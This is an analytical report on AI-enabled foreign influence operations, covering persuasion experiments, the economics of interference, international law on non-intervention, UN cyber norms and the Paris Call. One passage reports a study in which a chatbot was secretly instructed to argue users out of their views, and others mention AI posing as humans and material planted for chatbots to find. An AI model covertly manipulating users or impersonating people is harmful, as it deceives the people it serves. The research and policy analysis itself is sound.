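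AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants largely could not tell them apart.

Five to ten months later, however, AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect after about four and a half months. A government that wanted to change an election result would therefore have to hold most of its conversations close to the vote, or keep repeating them.

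### Reaching people who did not ask to be persuaded

People in these experiments had agreed to take part, and conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes. In the *Nature* experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A covert campaign has to find its audience and then persuade people without their noticing.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured how much covert persuasion by a chatbot changes people's political views. The participants were 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who first spent four weeks getting used to a custom-built chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other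 two groups used the chatbot without these instructions, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert chatbot moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% range −1.6 to 3.7), which could easily be chance. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was just detectable, about a tenth the size of the open one.

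Part of the problem was that the covert chatbot rarely raised basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had picked a topic that comes up easily and later added features to prompt discussion of the economy. But even the users who did encounter it changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation. A passing remark is a weak argument, and a longer argument would have been easier to notice. The covert chatbot's users were already slightly more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

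Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum and one side trails by 1 percentage point, or 100,000 votes. To tie, it has to persuade 50,000 opponents to switch sides. The table shows how many opponents a campaign would have to reach to do that, based on the effects that Velez and colleagues measured. The middle row is calculated as if the effect of the open conversation fades as much as opinions did in the 2026 experiments.

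| Method | Share of opponents who switch | Opponents the campaign must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Open conversation just before the vote | 21% | About 240,000 |
| Open conversation five to ten months earlier | About 3% | About 1.6 million |
| Eight weeks with a covertly biased chatbot | 1% | 5 million |

The losing side has only about 5.05 million opponents, so the covert chatbot would have to reach nearly all of them. Even the estimate in the first row is optimistic, because Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and they expect smaller effects in a high-profile election.

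The experiment does not show what a determined government could do. The researchers deliberately gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train the model to be more persuasive. The experiment also imitated a company that controls a chatbot, but most governments meddling abroad do not control one. They are more likely to plant material for chatbots to find, and Velez and colleagues think that biased sources could have larger effects than those they measured.

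Governments can also have AI pose as a person and start conversations with strangers. The 2026 experiments suggest that AI would lose much of its advantage if it had to pass as human. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to replies of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A covert campaign would have to accept similar limits, because a fake acquaintance who sent 300 words within a second would arouse suspicion. The campaign would still have a persuader as good as a champion debater, and could run thousands of copies of it, if strangers were willing to talk to it. Anthropic found low engagement in real campaigns, which suggests that reaching people is harder than persuading them.

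### Aims other than votes

Many influence operations can succeed without changing a vote. Some aim to make people distrust their institutions or one another, which does not require persuading them of any particular belief. Wichita Liberty's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections*, a blog's summary of a declassified American intelligence assessment, reports that Russia's operation exploited social divisions, including disputes about COVID-19 and racial justice. The intelligence agencies did not assess whether it affected the election's result.

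A state can also benefit from a few days of confusion. The fabricated warning about La Paz's water supply forced Bolivia's government to respond, whether or not it changed anyone's politics. Discovery may not hurt such a campaign, since news that foreigners are manipulating public debate can itself make people more distrustful.

Other operations have very small audiences. The Emirati operator who profiled 18 members of the European Parliament needed to influence only a few decision-makers. A government that wants to silence an exiled critic needs to reach only the critic and the people around them. AI suits this work because it can give each target sustained attention. A security service could, for example, have AI impersonate an activist whom exiles trust, as operators linked to the exiled Iranian movement did. The low average effects in the experiments are weak evidence of how well such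 campaigns work, because a campaign can succeed by frightening one person into no longer speaking in public.

### Why weak operations continue

A campaign that will probably fail can still be worth running if it is cheap. Suppose a government would gain the equivalent of $10 billion from a friendlier winner in a foreign election, and a covert campaign raises the chance of that result by 0.1 percentage points. The campaign's expected benefit is $10 million. If it costs $5 million, the expected net gain is $5 million. If AI cuts the cost to $500,000, the expected net gain rises to $9.5 million.

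The change is greater for minor targets. If the friendlier winner were worth only $1 billion, the same campaign would be worth $1 million. At the old cost, the government would not bother, and would keep a promise not to interfere even without any threat of punishment. At the new cost, it would gain $500,000 by breaking the promise. These figures are invented, but they fit Knake's observation, made before today's chatbots, that most countries could afford to interfere in American elections at every level from municipal to congressional. Cheap AI thus gives governments a reason to interfere where they previously had none, and where fewer people are watching.

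The temptation to break the promise also depends on what leaders believe a campaign can achieve. Operators tend to exaggerate their results, so leaders may overestimate T − R.

### Whether small effects make a deal easier

If AI-enabled influence operations achieve little, a government gives up little by renouncing them, so its promise should be easier to believe. But its rival also gains little from the promise and has less reason to offer anything in return.

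If influence operations were less powerful, a state would gain less by breaking the promise (T − R), but it would also lose less in each later round if cooperation ended (R − P). In the repeated game, these two effects cancel out. With both quantities at 2 and a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, the chance of discovery had to be at least 11% for the promise to hold. If influence operations were only a tenth as powerful, both quantities would fall to 0.2 and the threshold would still be 11%.

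The difference comes from burdens that do not shrink with the stakes. If checking compliance reduced each government's payoff by 0.3 per period, a deal worth 2 per period would still be worthwhile, but one worth 0.2 would leave both governments worse off than having no deal. Outside penalties, by contrast, help more when the stakes are small. If discovery also led to sanctions worth 2, the threshold would fall only from 11% to 10% at the original stakes, but to about 5% at a tenth of the stakes. Weaker operations therefore strengthen the case for a simple agreement with penalties over an elaborate one with inspections.

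The gain from breaking the promise can shrink while the loss from renewed interference stays large. If T − R were 0.2 but each government still put its loss from renewed interference at 1 per period, a chance of discovery just over 2% would be enough to deter it from breaking the promise. In campaigns against exiles, by contrast, the government that silences a critic may gain a great deal, while leaders of the country where the critic lives would notice little loss and are unlikely to give up a useful agreement over it.

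## What exactly would be forbidden

Depending on how two governments worded their promise, frightening an exiled critic into silence might not break it. In the repeated game, everyone can tell a violation from permitted conduct once the facts are known, but real agreements leave room for argument. A government that honestly believed it was within the rules will see a penalty as unprovoked, so a vague text can end a deal just as a false alarm can. A government that cheated on purpose can claim that it read the text differently, and its rival may hesitate to give up a useful deal over an arguable case.

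In 2015 the United States and China pledged not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. According to RUSI's *UN Norms*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, the pledge collapsed within months, in particular because they disagreed about what it forbade. Both accepted spying on companies for national security, but China counted building up its own technology as national security.

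### Six hard cases

Few people would dispute that a ministry running a thousand fake accounts abroad is interfering. These six cases are harder:

- A government openly pays for an independent news site abroad that criticises the local authorities.
- A state broadcaster uses AI to translate its bulletins into 20 languages.
- A president endorses a candidate in another country's election.
- A ministry hires a marketing firm to praise its policies abroad, through accounts that never mention the client.
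- A patriotic volunteer, unpaid and acting on nobody's orders, uses a chatbot to write posts attacking a foreign politician.
- An intelligence service steals a foreign party's emails and passes them to journalists, unaltered, without revealing its role.

Two governments could ban all interference in each other's internal affairs, only covert interference, only interference in elections, or any use of AI for foreign influence. The table shows what each ban would forbid if applied literally.

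| | All interference | Covert interference only | Elections only | Any use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open funding for independent media | Forbidden | Allowed | Unclear | Depends on the newsroom's software |
| State broadcaster translating with AI | Forbidden | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden |
| Leader endorsing a candidate | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed, unless AI helped to draft it |
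| Marketing firm with a hidden client | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if it targets a vote | Forbidden if the firm uses AI |
| Patriotic volunteer | Outside the ban | Outside the ban | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |
| Leak of true documents | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if it targets a vote | Allowed, if nobody used AI |

The volunteer escapes every version because a promise binds only the government that makes it.

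### The rule against intervention

International law's rule of non-intervention already forbids some interference. The leading statement of the rule is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (1986), which decided Nicaragua's case against the United States for supporting the contras, rebels trying to overthrow the Nicaraguan government. The court held that an unlawful intervention uses coercion on a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. It called coercion "the very essence" of prohibited intervention.

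The judges found that the United States had committed a clear breach by giving the contras money, training, weapons and intelligence. It had also stopped economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% and imposed a trade embargo. The judges declined, in a single sentence, to treat those measures as a breach, so severe pressure on a country can be lawful.

Two other passages bear on funding for independent media. The judges rejected the idea that a request from an opposition group could justify foreign support, because any state could then intervene at any time. So a news site's request for foreign money does not by itself make the money lawful. The judges also accepted humanitarian aid only if the donor gave it to everyone in need, not just the contras and their dependants. By analogy, training open to any journalist is easier to defend than grants reserved for outlets that oppose the government.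 The analogy is loose, since a newspaper does not coerce a government as armed rebels do. But Wu, in a note in the Harvard International Law Journal, argues for stricter scrutiny of foreign involvement that claims a benevolent purpose and uses no force, because such claims often hide self-interest.

The judges acknowledged that states broke the rule fairly often. They still considered it law because governments that intervened gave political reasons rather than claiming a new legal right to intervene. The United States, for example, justified its conduct towards Nicaragua in law only as collective self-defence. So governments can all affirm a rule without much reason to expect one another to follow it.

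### Whether deceiving voters is coercion

*Suitability of the Principle of Non-Intervention to Regulate Cyber Information Operations* (Lipovský, 2024) confirms that elections are clearly among the matters each state may decide for itself. The dispute is about coercion, which the judges in the Nicaragua case did not define. *Disinformation Online and the Principle of Non-Intervention* (Czepulonis, 2025) follows earlier scholarship in separating two forms of coercion. In extortion, a state makes a demand and threatens harm if the other refuses. In control, a state takes the decision away from the other, for example by changing the vote totals, and the victim may never notice. Influence operations seldom include a demand, so a lawyer who considers them unlawful usually has to argue that they amount to control.

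Lipovský places campaigns aimed at foreign voters in a grey zone between tampering with the vote count, which lawyers widely regard as unlawful, and clearly sourced foreign media, which they widely regard as lawful.

Such campaigns are arguably not coercion, because public debate continues, voters who have read a false post still decide how to vote, and the state still counts the ballots and seats the winner. CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, a legal guide from NATO's cyber defence research centre, does not treat persuasion or propaganda alone as coercion. The Czech government takes the same view of propaganda in a position paper published by the Cyber Policy Portal. Politicians also often mislead voters in their own countries, and if deception alone were coercion, a misleading press release from a foreign ministry could break the same rule as arming rebels.

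Wheatley (2020) argues in *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-intervention Principle* that disinformation intended to manipulate a population's views is coercion. Czepulonis explains that Wheatley borrows from philosophical work on individuals, in which one person can coerce another by manipulating their beliefs. Czepulonis warns against applying this directly to states because they respond to pressure differently.

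Other lawyers ask whether the target could reasonably have resisted. This test does not give a clear answer either, because voters can easily ignore a post from a stranger but cannot guard against a deception they have not noticed.

Lipovský takes a middle position: a campaign could be unlawful even if it failed, provided that it was linked closely enough to a possible change in the result. A campaign affects a state only indirectly, through its voters, and one sentence on economic pressure in the Nicaragua judgment could be read as leaving indirect methods that do not involve force outside the prohibition on intervention. Lipovský considers that sentence too little to support so general a conclusion, and points out that the UN General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states prohibits coercion by economic, political "or any other type of measures". But Lipovský concedes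 that governments have not yet endorsed this interpretation.

Most of the governments that have published positions are more cautious. Germany accepts that disinformation could be akin to coercion if it deliberately incited riots that seriously disrupted an election. Norway goes further and would treat stealing and publishing confidential information to alter an election result as a violation. Britain and Australia have referred to manipulating an electoral system to change the result. Broeders (2021), in *The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference and the public core of the internet*, objects that a changed result is hard to measure, let alone prove, because so many factors affect an election. Levin's averages over hundreds of elections, for example, could not establish how a campaign affected any single one.

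The disagreement is unlikely to end soon. In 2025, Mingashang's *The principle of non-intervention in international law* proposed that the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, study the rule because experts and state representatives remained "deeply divided" over its scope. According to a post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, states of the Global South are largely absent from the debate about disinformation, although the African Union published a common position on international law in cyberspace in 2024.

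Two governments can promise each other more than the law requires, so they do not have to wait for lawyers to settle what it forbids. But they would have to define the forbidden conduct themselves. If they only promised to respect the principle of non-intervention, each could continue most of its AI-enabled influence operations and claim it was keeping its word.

### All interference, and the dispute over "information security"

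The simplest text would drop the requirement of coercion and ban all interference. Some governments already use the word that broadly. In 2017 Saudi Arabia and its allies cut off Qatar and demanded, among other things, that it close Al Jazeera, a broadcaster that operates openly. A year later, Canada's foreign ministry called on Twitter for the release of a jailed Saudi blogger. Czepulonis recounts that Saudi Arabia called this interference and suspended trade deals, flights and student exchanges. China described a UN report on human rights in Xinjiang in similar terms in 2022, but did not allege a breach of the non-intervention rule.

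Russia and China have tried to write a broad ban into international agreements under the name of information security. Western governments usually speak of cybersecurity, meaning the protection of computers, networks and data. Moscow and Beijing use "information security" to also cover protecting a society from harmful content. In 2011 Russia, China and two other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security bloc, sent the UN a draft code of conduct. It asked states to cooperate in curbing information that incites terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability. A revised draft from 2015 included a promise not to use information technology to interfere in other states' internal affairs or to undermine their stability. The UN adopted neither draft, and China proposed almost the same promise again in the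 UN talks that Broeders studied.

Russia and China can make a serious case for this approach. A foreign campaign that sets ethnic groups against each other can do more harm than a hacked server, so it seems arbitrary to protect only the server. Western governments have come closer to this view since 2016. Broeders notes that Russia's social media campaign in that year's American election was largely legal, apart from some identity theft and impersonation, yet Americans regarded it as an attack on their democracy. The 1970 declaration, which Western states supported, also gives every state the right to choose its political and cultural system without interference "in any form". American companies run many of the world's largest online platforms, and the CIA has run covert campaigns on Chinese social media. Russia and China could reasonably conclude that rules covering only networks would restrain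 their hackers but not American influence.

Western states object that "undermining stability" describes a message's effect on a government, regardless of whether the message is true or its source is open. An accurate report about a president's stolen fortune may undermine stability precisely because it is accurate. A duty to curb such information would also make each signatory censor its own residents on behalf of the others. Germany, for example, might have to restrain an exiled Russian newspaper in Berlin. Western states already answer complaints like Saudi Arabia's and China's by arguing that international obligations partly govern how a government treats its citizens, so the government may not decide this freely and criticism of it is not intervention. Austria, Canada and Sweden, among others, explicitly treat open criticism as lawful.

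The Western objection is stronger on the wording, since the drafts contain no test to distinguish a covert smear from honest journalism. But the narrower alternatives that Western states have proposed also leave a gap. The Dutch government, for example, proposed that states should not disrupt the technical infrastructure essential to elections, which would protect voting machines but would not cover large numbers of fake voters arguing online.

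This reflects a disagreement about the kind of agreement states need. In UN talks that ended in 2025, the European Union, Japan and Australia were among those who wanted to apply existing law, while Russia, China, Iran and Cuba were among those who wanted new binding rules (Gronke and Steinbrecher 2026, *International law*). Brazil and the Philippines saw no contradiction between the two. RUSI suggests that Russia first proposed a binding agreement in 1998 to hold back the United States in a military technology where Russia was far behind.

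Two governments could easily sign a ban on all interference, but they could not keep it. Each would interpret it differently, and both would be in breach from the first day, because ordinary diplomacy includes criticising other governments and trying to influence them. The Organization of American States already has such a ban, and the United States has broken it repeatedly. If both sides are always in violation, neither can tell from an accusation whether the other has started to cheat.

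### Covert interference only

A ban on covert interference would depend on whether a government hides its role, so nobody would have to decide whether a message is true, harmful or destabilising. A president could endorse a foreign candidate, and a state broadcaster could translate its bulletins with AI, as long as audiences knew who was speaking. A marketing firm working for a government would have to name its client or stop the campaign.

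However, a disclosure can be easy to miss. The Hanover Institute disclosed its sponsor, but in places where people using a chatbot might never look. The two governments could require that an ordinary reader be able to see who is behind a message without searching. Even then, a chatbot could leave out a prominent label when summarising the page, and the government that published the page could truthfully say it had hidden nothing.

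Funding for independent media is a harder case for democracies than the table suggests, because they sometimes have good reasons to keep it secret. In a repressive country, a journalist can be imprisoned for accepting an open grant. During the Cold War, the CIA secretly funded Radio Free Europe, which broadcast to Eastern Europe and presented itself as a project of private American donors. A ban on covert interference would have forbidden that arrangement. If the ban exempted outlets that control their own content, Russia could claim the exemption for a front like the Dark Clark think tank, whose unwitting staff wrote most of its output.

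Leaking authentic documents would break this promise if the intelligence service concealed its role. In 2016, Russian military intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party and from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. Broeders describes how the emails then appeared through outlets including WikiLeaks at politically significant moments. If Moscow had published them under its own name, the ban would not have covered the publication, although laws against hacking would still have covered the theft. This follows from the purpose of the ban, because readers who knew that Moscow had chosen the emails and the timing could have taken that into account.

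The promise has to exclude volunteers. A government can reasonably answer for firms it pays, but answering for every citizen who posts about foreign politics would require it to police their speech, which is the Western objection to the information security drafts. A workable test would be whether the state paid or instructed the people involved. Many cases would still be disputable, such as a youth organisation that receives public funds, or officials who publish talking points and later reward the bloggers who use them.

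Russia and China would probably find this line lopsided, because it would leave the United States free to openly fund critical media and promote democracy abroad. The United States has long refused to give up these activities, which are among those Moscow and Beijing most resent. The line would also forbid the conduct that is hardest to observe, so two governments could agree on what "covert" means and still be unable to tell whether the other is acting covertly.

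### Elections only

A promise could naturally be limited to elections, because governments agree more about them than about any other area. They accept that elections are an internal matter and that falsifying the results is intervention. Election dates are also public, so the promise could cover a fixed period.

It is difficult to decide how long before an election a ban should start. American presidential campaigns last well over a year, and congressional elections fall every two years, so a ban that covered whole campaigns would apply to the United States almost permanently. In many parliamentary systems, a prime minister can call an early election, so a lawful operation could become a violation within days.

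Negotiators would also have to decide which subjects the ban would cover. The China-linked accounts that complained about data centres and electricity bills were discussing a subject that candidates also argue about, but they were not necessarily supporting any candidate. An elections-only ban would have missed the false warning about La Paz's water supply, which came during protests rather than a campaign. But if read literally, it would cover a president's open endorsement of a foreign candidate, which many governments would want to keep legal. Negotiators would probably end up banning only covert interference in elections.

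A bigger problem is that an elections-only agreement would protect the two countries unequally. China holds no competitive national elections, so it would gain very little from Washington's promise. In the repeated game, R − P is close to zero for China, so its own promise would be hard to believe unless it received something else in return. An agreement that also covered covert campaigns between elections would benefit Beijing more, since it has been the target of such campaigns.

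### The tool or the act

A ban on any use of AI for foreign influence looks attractive because it avoids arguments about truth, secrecy and intent. It also addresses the new risk that AI could make interference cheap enough to be worthwhile even in minor elections. If so, removing AI would raise the cost again and reduce the temptation.

But ordinary office software, including word processors, email programs, search engines and translation services, now uses AI. A press attaché who used it to shorten a statement for foreign journalists would break the promise, perhaps without knowing it. A state broadcaster that used it would also break the promise, although its audience knows who is speaking. A ministry could employ a thousand people to impersonate foreigners by hand and still comply. The ban also would not have hindered Dark Clark much, since it depended little on AI.

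Bans on tools work better when the tool has few innocent uses. When it has many, negotiators usually have to limit the ban to certain purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals in general but exempts peaceful uses such as industry and medicine, because factories and water companies need chlorine. An equivalent rule for AI would forbid governments only from using it to deceive people abroad, so its scope would depend mostly on how "deceive" was defined. A ban on an act also lasts longer than a ban on a tool. RUSI notes that the eleven UN cyber norms of 2015 do not address AI, but a clear promise not to impersonate foreign citizens would not need amending each time someone invented a new way to do it.

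There is still an argument for naming AI in the text when it makes a particular act practical on a new scale. For example, two governments could promise not to have AI pose as a human in conversations with each other's citizens. The broadcaster, the president and the press attaché would not violate this promise, but the marketing firm would as soon as AI began chatting on its own as the firm's invented personas. The leak of true documents would need a separate rule. Negotiators would also have to decide whether a conversation counts as human if a clerk reads and sends each reply the AI suggests. If it does, one clerk could keep dozens of conversations going at once.

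## UN cyber norms, the 2018 Paris Call and other public pledges

Negotiators drafting a ban on AI impersonation could build on existing pledges. UN members have endorsed norms for how states should behave online, and about 80 or more governments have joined the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which France launched in 2018. Norms are shared expectations that usually have no legal force. These pledges also do not name a partner who would stop cooperating with a government that broke them, as a deal between two rivals would.

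### How the UN makes a cyber norm

Cybersecurity has been on the UN's agenda since 1998. From 2004, the General Assembly assigned the subject to groups of governmental experts from 15 to 25 countries, who met in private and could report only what they all accepted. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) counts six of these groups. Four produced a report, and two ended without one.

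The 2015 UN group, whose 20 members included the United States, Russia and China, wrote the 11 voluntary norms that states still use. That December the General Assembly, without a vote, called on all states to be guided by them. States did not sign or ratify the norms. UN norms of this kind get their standing from a text that no participant blocked, the Assembly's endorsement, and later reports that repeat them.

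In 2018 the process split. The United States sponsored another expert group, while Russia sponsored an open-ended working group, which every UN member could join. Both reported in 2021 and kept the 11 norms. A second working group then met until 11 July 2025, when its members agreed to replace it with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the General Assembly endorsed this in resolution 80/16. The Global Mechanism held its first substantive session in New York on 20–24 July 2026 and will review how it works every five years.

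The UN process on cyber norms still decides by consensus, which EU Cyber Direct says gives any state a de facto veto. The United States, Russia, China and Iran would therefore all have to agree to a norm against covert influence.

Fearon argued that governments bargain hard only over agreements they expect to hold. Two decades of talks are weaker evidence for the UN norms than they might seem, because much of the bargaining has been about procedure. Delegates to the working group devoted negotiating effort to what should succeed it, and delegates at the July 2026 session disagreed over who may appoint the people who run the new body's subgroups.

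### What the eleven norms cover

In paragraph 22 of the working group's final report, the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), states note "a worrying increase in States' malicious use of ICT-enabled covert information campaigns" aimed at another state's processes, systems and stability. ICT, short for information and communications technologies, is the UN's term for digital technology. The states add that such campaigns undermine trust and can threaten international peace. The 2021 expert group used nearly the same words.

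However, paragraph 22 is in the chapter on threats, whose only recommendation is to keep discussing them. The rules are in the next chapter, which builds on the 11 norms of 2015. The table paraphrases each norm.

| Norm | What states should do | Bearing on a covert influence campaign |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Cooperate to prevent practices acknowledged to be harmful | Could cover campaigns, but names none |
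| (b) | Weigh all relevant information after an incident | Guides the victim's response |
| (c) | Not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts | Applies if the campaign breaks international law |
| (d) | Cooperate against terrorist and criminal uses | Applies to crimes such as identity theft |
| (e) | Respect human rights online | Protects exiled critics from surveillance, and limits censorship as a defence |
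| (f) | Not damage or impair critical infrastructure in breach of international law | Forbids sabotaging voting systems |
| (g) | Protect their own critical infrastructure | Defensive only |
| (h) | Help states whose critical infrastructure is under attack | Applies if hackers attack an election system |
| (i) | Secure supply chains and curb harmful hidden functions | Might cover a secretly biased chatbot |
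| (j) | Report software vulnerabilities responsibly | None |
| (k) | Not attack other states' cyber emergency teams, or misuse their own | None |

None of the 11 forbids covert influence campaigns as such. Four come close enough for a lawyer to try.

Norm (f) could apply to some election interference because the 2021 expert group counted electoral processes as critical infrastructure. A government that sent voters the wrong polling date would arguably impair the running of the election, but one that used fake accounts to argue for a candidate would leave the polling stations, rolls and ballots working as before. Norms (c) and (f) also cover only activity that already breaks international law, so both depend on the unsettled question of whether deceiving voters amounts to coercion.

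Norm (i) might apply to a company that built secret political instructions into a chatbot on a government's behalf, like those Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot. But the drafters were thinking of back doors in equipment and software, and most governments would resist extending the norm to chatbot instructions.

The best argument that these norms cover covert information campaigns combines norm (a) with paragraph 22. Under norm (a), states agreed to cooperate in preventing practices they acknowledge to be harmful. In paragraph 22, part of a consensus text, they acknowledged that covert information campaigns can threaten peace. A government that runs one therefore acts against both. But norm (a) is only a commitment to cooperate, and paragraph 22 condemns "malicious" campaigns, a word few governments would apply to their own.

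In the 2025 report, states reaffirmed that the norms are not meant to rule out anything that international law permits, which weakens all four readings. The norms therefore prohibit covert persuasion only if international law already does, and in that case they mainly add guidance on matters such as tolerating proxies on one's territory.

### What delegates said about disinformation and AI in July 2026

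Many delegates raised AI and disinformation in the first session of the Global Mechanism. United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript, records Australia's concern that AI was making it easier to generate and spread propaganda. Zimbabwe complained of election interference and of AI that makes deception more convincing. Albania said that after hackers attacked its parliament, post office and prosecutors in March 2026, somebody tried to make the attacks more alarming by spreading disinformation about them on Telegram. Nigeria, speaking for the African Group, also listed disinformation and malicious AI among the group's concerns.

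Pakistan came closer to a proposal. At the next meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, its delegate blamed states as well as private groups for disinformation and asked the Global Mechanism to examine how disinformation helps to start and prolong wars.

Iran accused the United States and Israel of manipulating Instagram, X and Telegram to incite violence during the war. It also complained that earlier reports had left out threats it had identified, including "disinformation and cognitive operations". Anthropic was removing accounts of Iranian state propagandists in the same period, so even if the complaint was sincere, Iran's speech was not good evidence that it would refrain from such operations itself.

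The delegates did not agree that the Global Mechanism should take on disinformation. When the working group closed in 2025, they were still debating whether its mandate covered the subject, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. New Zealand wanted the new body to deal with AI only where it affects cybersecurity, because other UN bodies already discuss the rest. The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, named AI, ransomware, critical infrastructure and supply chains in her summary of the debate on threats, but not disinformation. She added that her list did not settle what later work would cover.

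That work falls to two thematic groups, which were due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. Countries including Germany and South Korea wanted the group on specific threats to begin with ransomware and critical infrastructure. China objected that choosing topics by how widely they were supported would turn consensus into a kind of voting. It argued that without agreement on topics, each country should be free to raise the questions it considers important. China's approach would make it easier for Pakistan or Iran to put disinformation on the agenda, but it would not make it easier for the group to agree on anything.

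The groups may also lack the companies and independent researchers who know most about covert campaigns, because any state can block an outside organisation without giving a reason. States blocked 50 of the first 92 applicants.

### What the Paris Call's signers promised

The Paris Call, which President Macron launched on 12 November 2018, is shorter than the UN texts and open to companies, cities and charities as well as governments. In the text published by the French Foreign Ministry, signers affirm their willingness to work together on nine aims. Principle 3 is to "strengthen our capacity to prevent malign interference by foreign actors" that is "aimed at undermining electoral processes through malicious cyber activities".

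Fifty-one governments backed the Paris Call at its launch. Microsoft's *An important step toward peace and security in the digital world* (2018) lists among them all 28 members of the European Union, 27 of NATO's 29 members, Japan, South Korea and Mexico. Axios' *More than 50 nations, but not U.S., sign onto cybersecurity pact* (2018) reported that the United States, Australia, Israel, Saudi Arabia, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea did not sign. The United States and the EU as an institution joined in November 2021. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces Initiatives on Space and Cybersecurity* (2021) described the Paris Call as a "voluntary commitment". Counts of supporting governments now range from 81 on the Paris Call's website, *For trust and security in cyberspace*, to more than 95 in a Canadian government summary.

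Russia, China and Iran have not joined the Paris Call, so it contains no promise from the three governments that American officials worry about most. The German Marshall Fund's *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* lists the diversity and credibility of the signatories among the factors that would determine the Call's influence on the UN talks.

It is unclear whether the Paris Call's signers promised to abstain from anything. The verbs in its nine aims are about protection (prevent, recover, strengthen, develop, promote). Under UN norm (f), by contrast, a state should not "conduct or knowingly support" certain attacks. The Paris Call reaffirms the UN norms, so its drafters knew that wording, but they did not use it for elections.

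On a more generous reading, signers that promised to help prevent interference implicitly promised not to commit it. They also condemned malicious cyber activity in peacetime, and a government cannot consistently condemn what it does itself.

Even so, the promise would cover only elections, and only "malicious cyber activities", which the text does not define. It would cover Russia's theft of Democratic Party emails in 2016, but probably not Russia's social media campaign in the same election, because the operators mostly posted through ordinary accounts instead of breaking into anything. Most AI-enabled influence operations resemble the social media campaign.

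The signers' later work also concentrated on defence. Canada, Microsoft and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American research group, led the work on Principle 3. The Government of Canada's *Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* describes the principle as covering disinformation as well as malicious cyber activities, which is broader than the principle's own text. The three held six workshops in 2020 and published a guide to good practice. They recommended, for example, paper backups of voter rolls, audits of a sample of ballots, and accurate information about voting well before polling day.

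Participants in one workshop tried to distinguish foreign interference from acceptable influence but found little consensus. They suggested defining interference by coercion, deception and intent, then checking that the definition did not cover public diplomacy. They also warned that intent can be hard to establish before the harm occurs.

Paris Call signatories set up six working groups in November 2020. Microsoft, the security company F-Secure and the University of Florence chaired the one on cyber norms, which published *Advancing International Cyber Norms* a year later. The report advised supporters to present any new norm as spelling out an existing one, because many countries resist new norms, including democracies that fear undemocratic governments would use them to strengthen repression. Neal Kushwaha, who advises governments and took part, wrote that international law protects the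 counting of votes but is not clear enough about influencing how voters think. None of the report's recommendations on elections would require a government to disclose or give up its own operations.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Such pledges have weaknesses besides their lack of legal force, as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence shows. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed on the first day. The convention binds the parties that ratify it.

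Article 5 comes closest to addressing foreign influence. Parties must take measures that seek to ensure nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes. They must also seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely, although this provision refers to each party's own democratic processes.

Article 3 then lets a party exempt any AI activity related to protecting its national security interests, and the convention doesn't cover matters of national defence. Governments usually give covert influence to intelligence services or the military, so most of it would fall outside the convention. To qualify for the national security exemption, an activity must comply with international law, which raises the dispute over coercion again, and must respect "its democratic institutions and processes". Read literally, "its" refers to the party using the AI, so the condition protects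 that party's own voters but not the foreign voters the operation targets.

A culture ministry that ran fake accounts during a foreign election might have more trouble claiming the national security exemption than a spy agency. But each government would be the first to judge what its national security requires. Israel signed the convention in September 2024 and less than a year later hired Clock Tower X to place material for chatbots. Even if it had been a full party by then, it could have argued that foreign opinion about its war was a matter of national security.

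At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made a narrower promise to work against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. No government was a party to it. The pledge covered faked audio, video and images of candidates, and false information about how to vote. It did not cover AI-written text, which makes up much of the output of the influence operations that OpenAI and Anthropic have since traced.

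### What signatories did afterwards

Investigators have caught at least two signers of the Paris Call running covert campaigns abroad. In December 2020, two years after France launched the Call and a month after its working groups began, Facebook removed a network of fake accounts that it linked to people associated with the French military. The accounts posed as locals, mostly in the Central African Republic and Mali, praised the French army and criticised Russia. On the same day, Facebook removed Russian networks active in the Central African Republic, which was about to hold an election. Their fake accounts had been arguing with the French ones.

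The other case is the United States. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, removed accounts that it linked to people associated with the American military. The accounts posed as locals in the Middle East and Central Asia, and some were still active months after the United States joined the Paris Call. Researchers at Stanford University and the analysis firm Graphika found that most of the posts got very little engagement.

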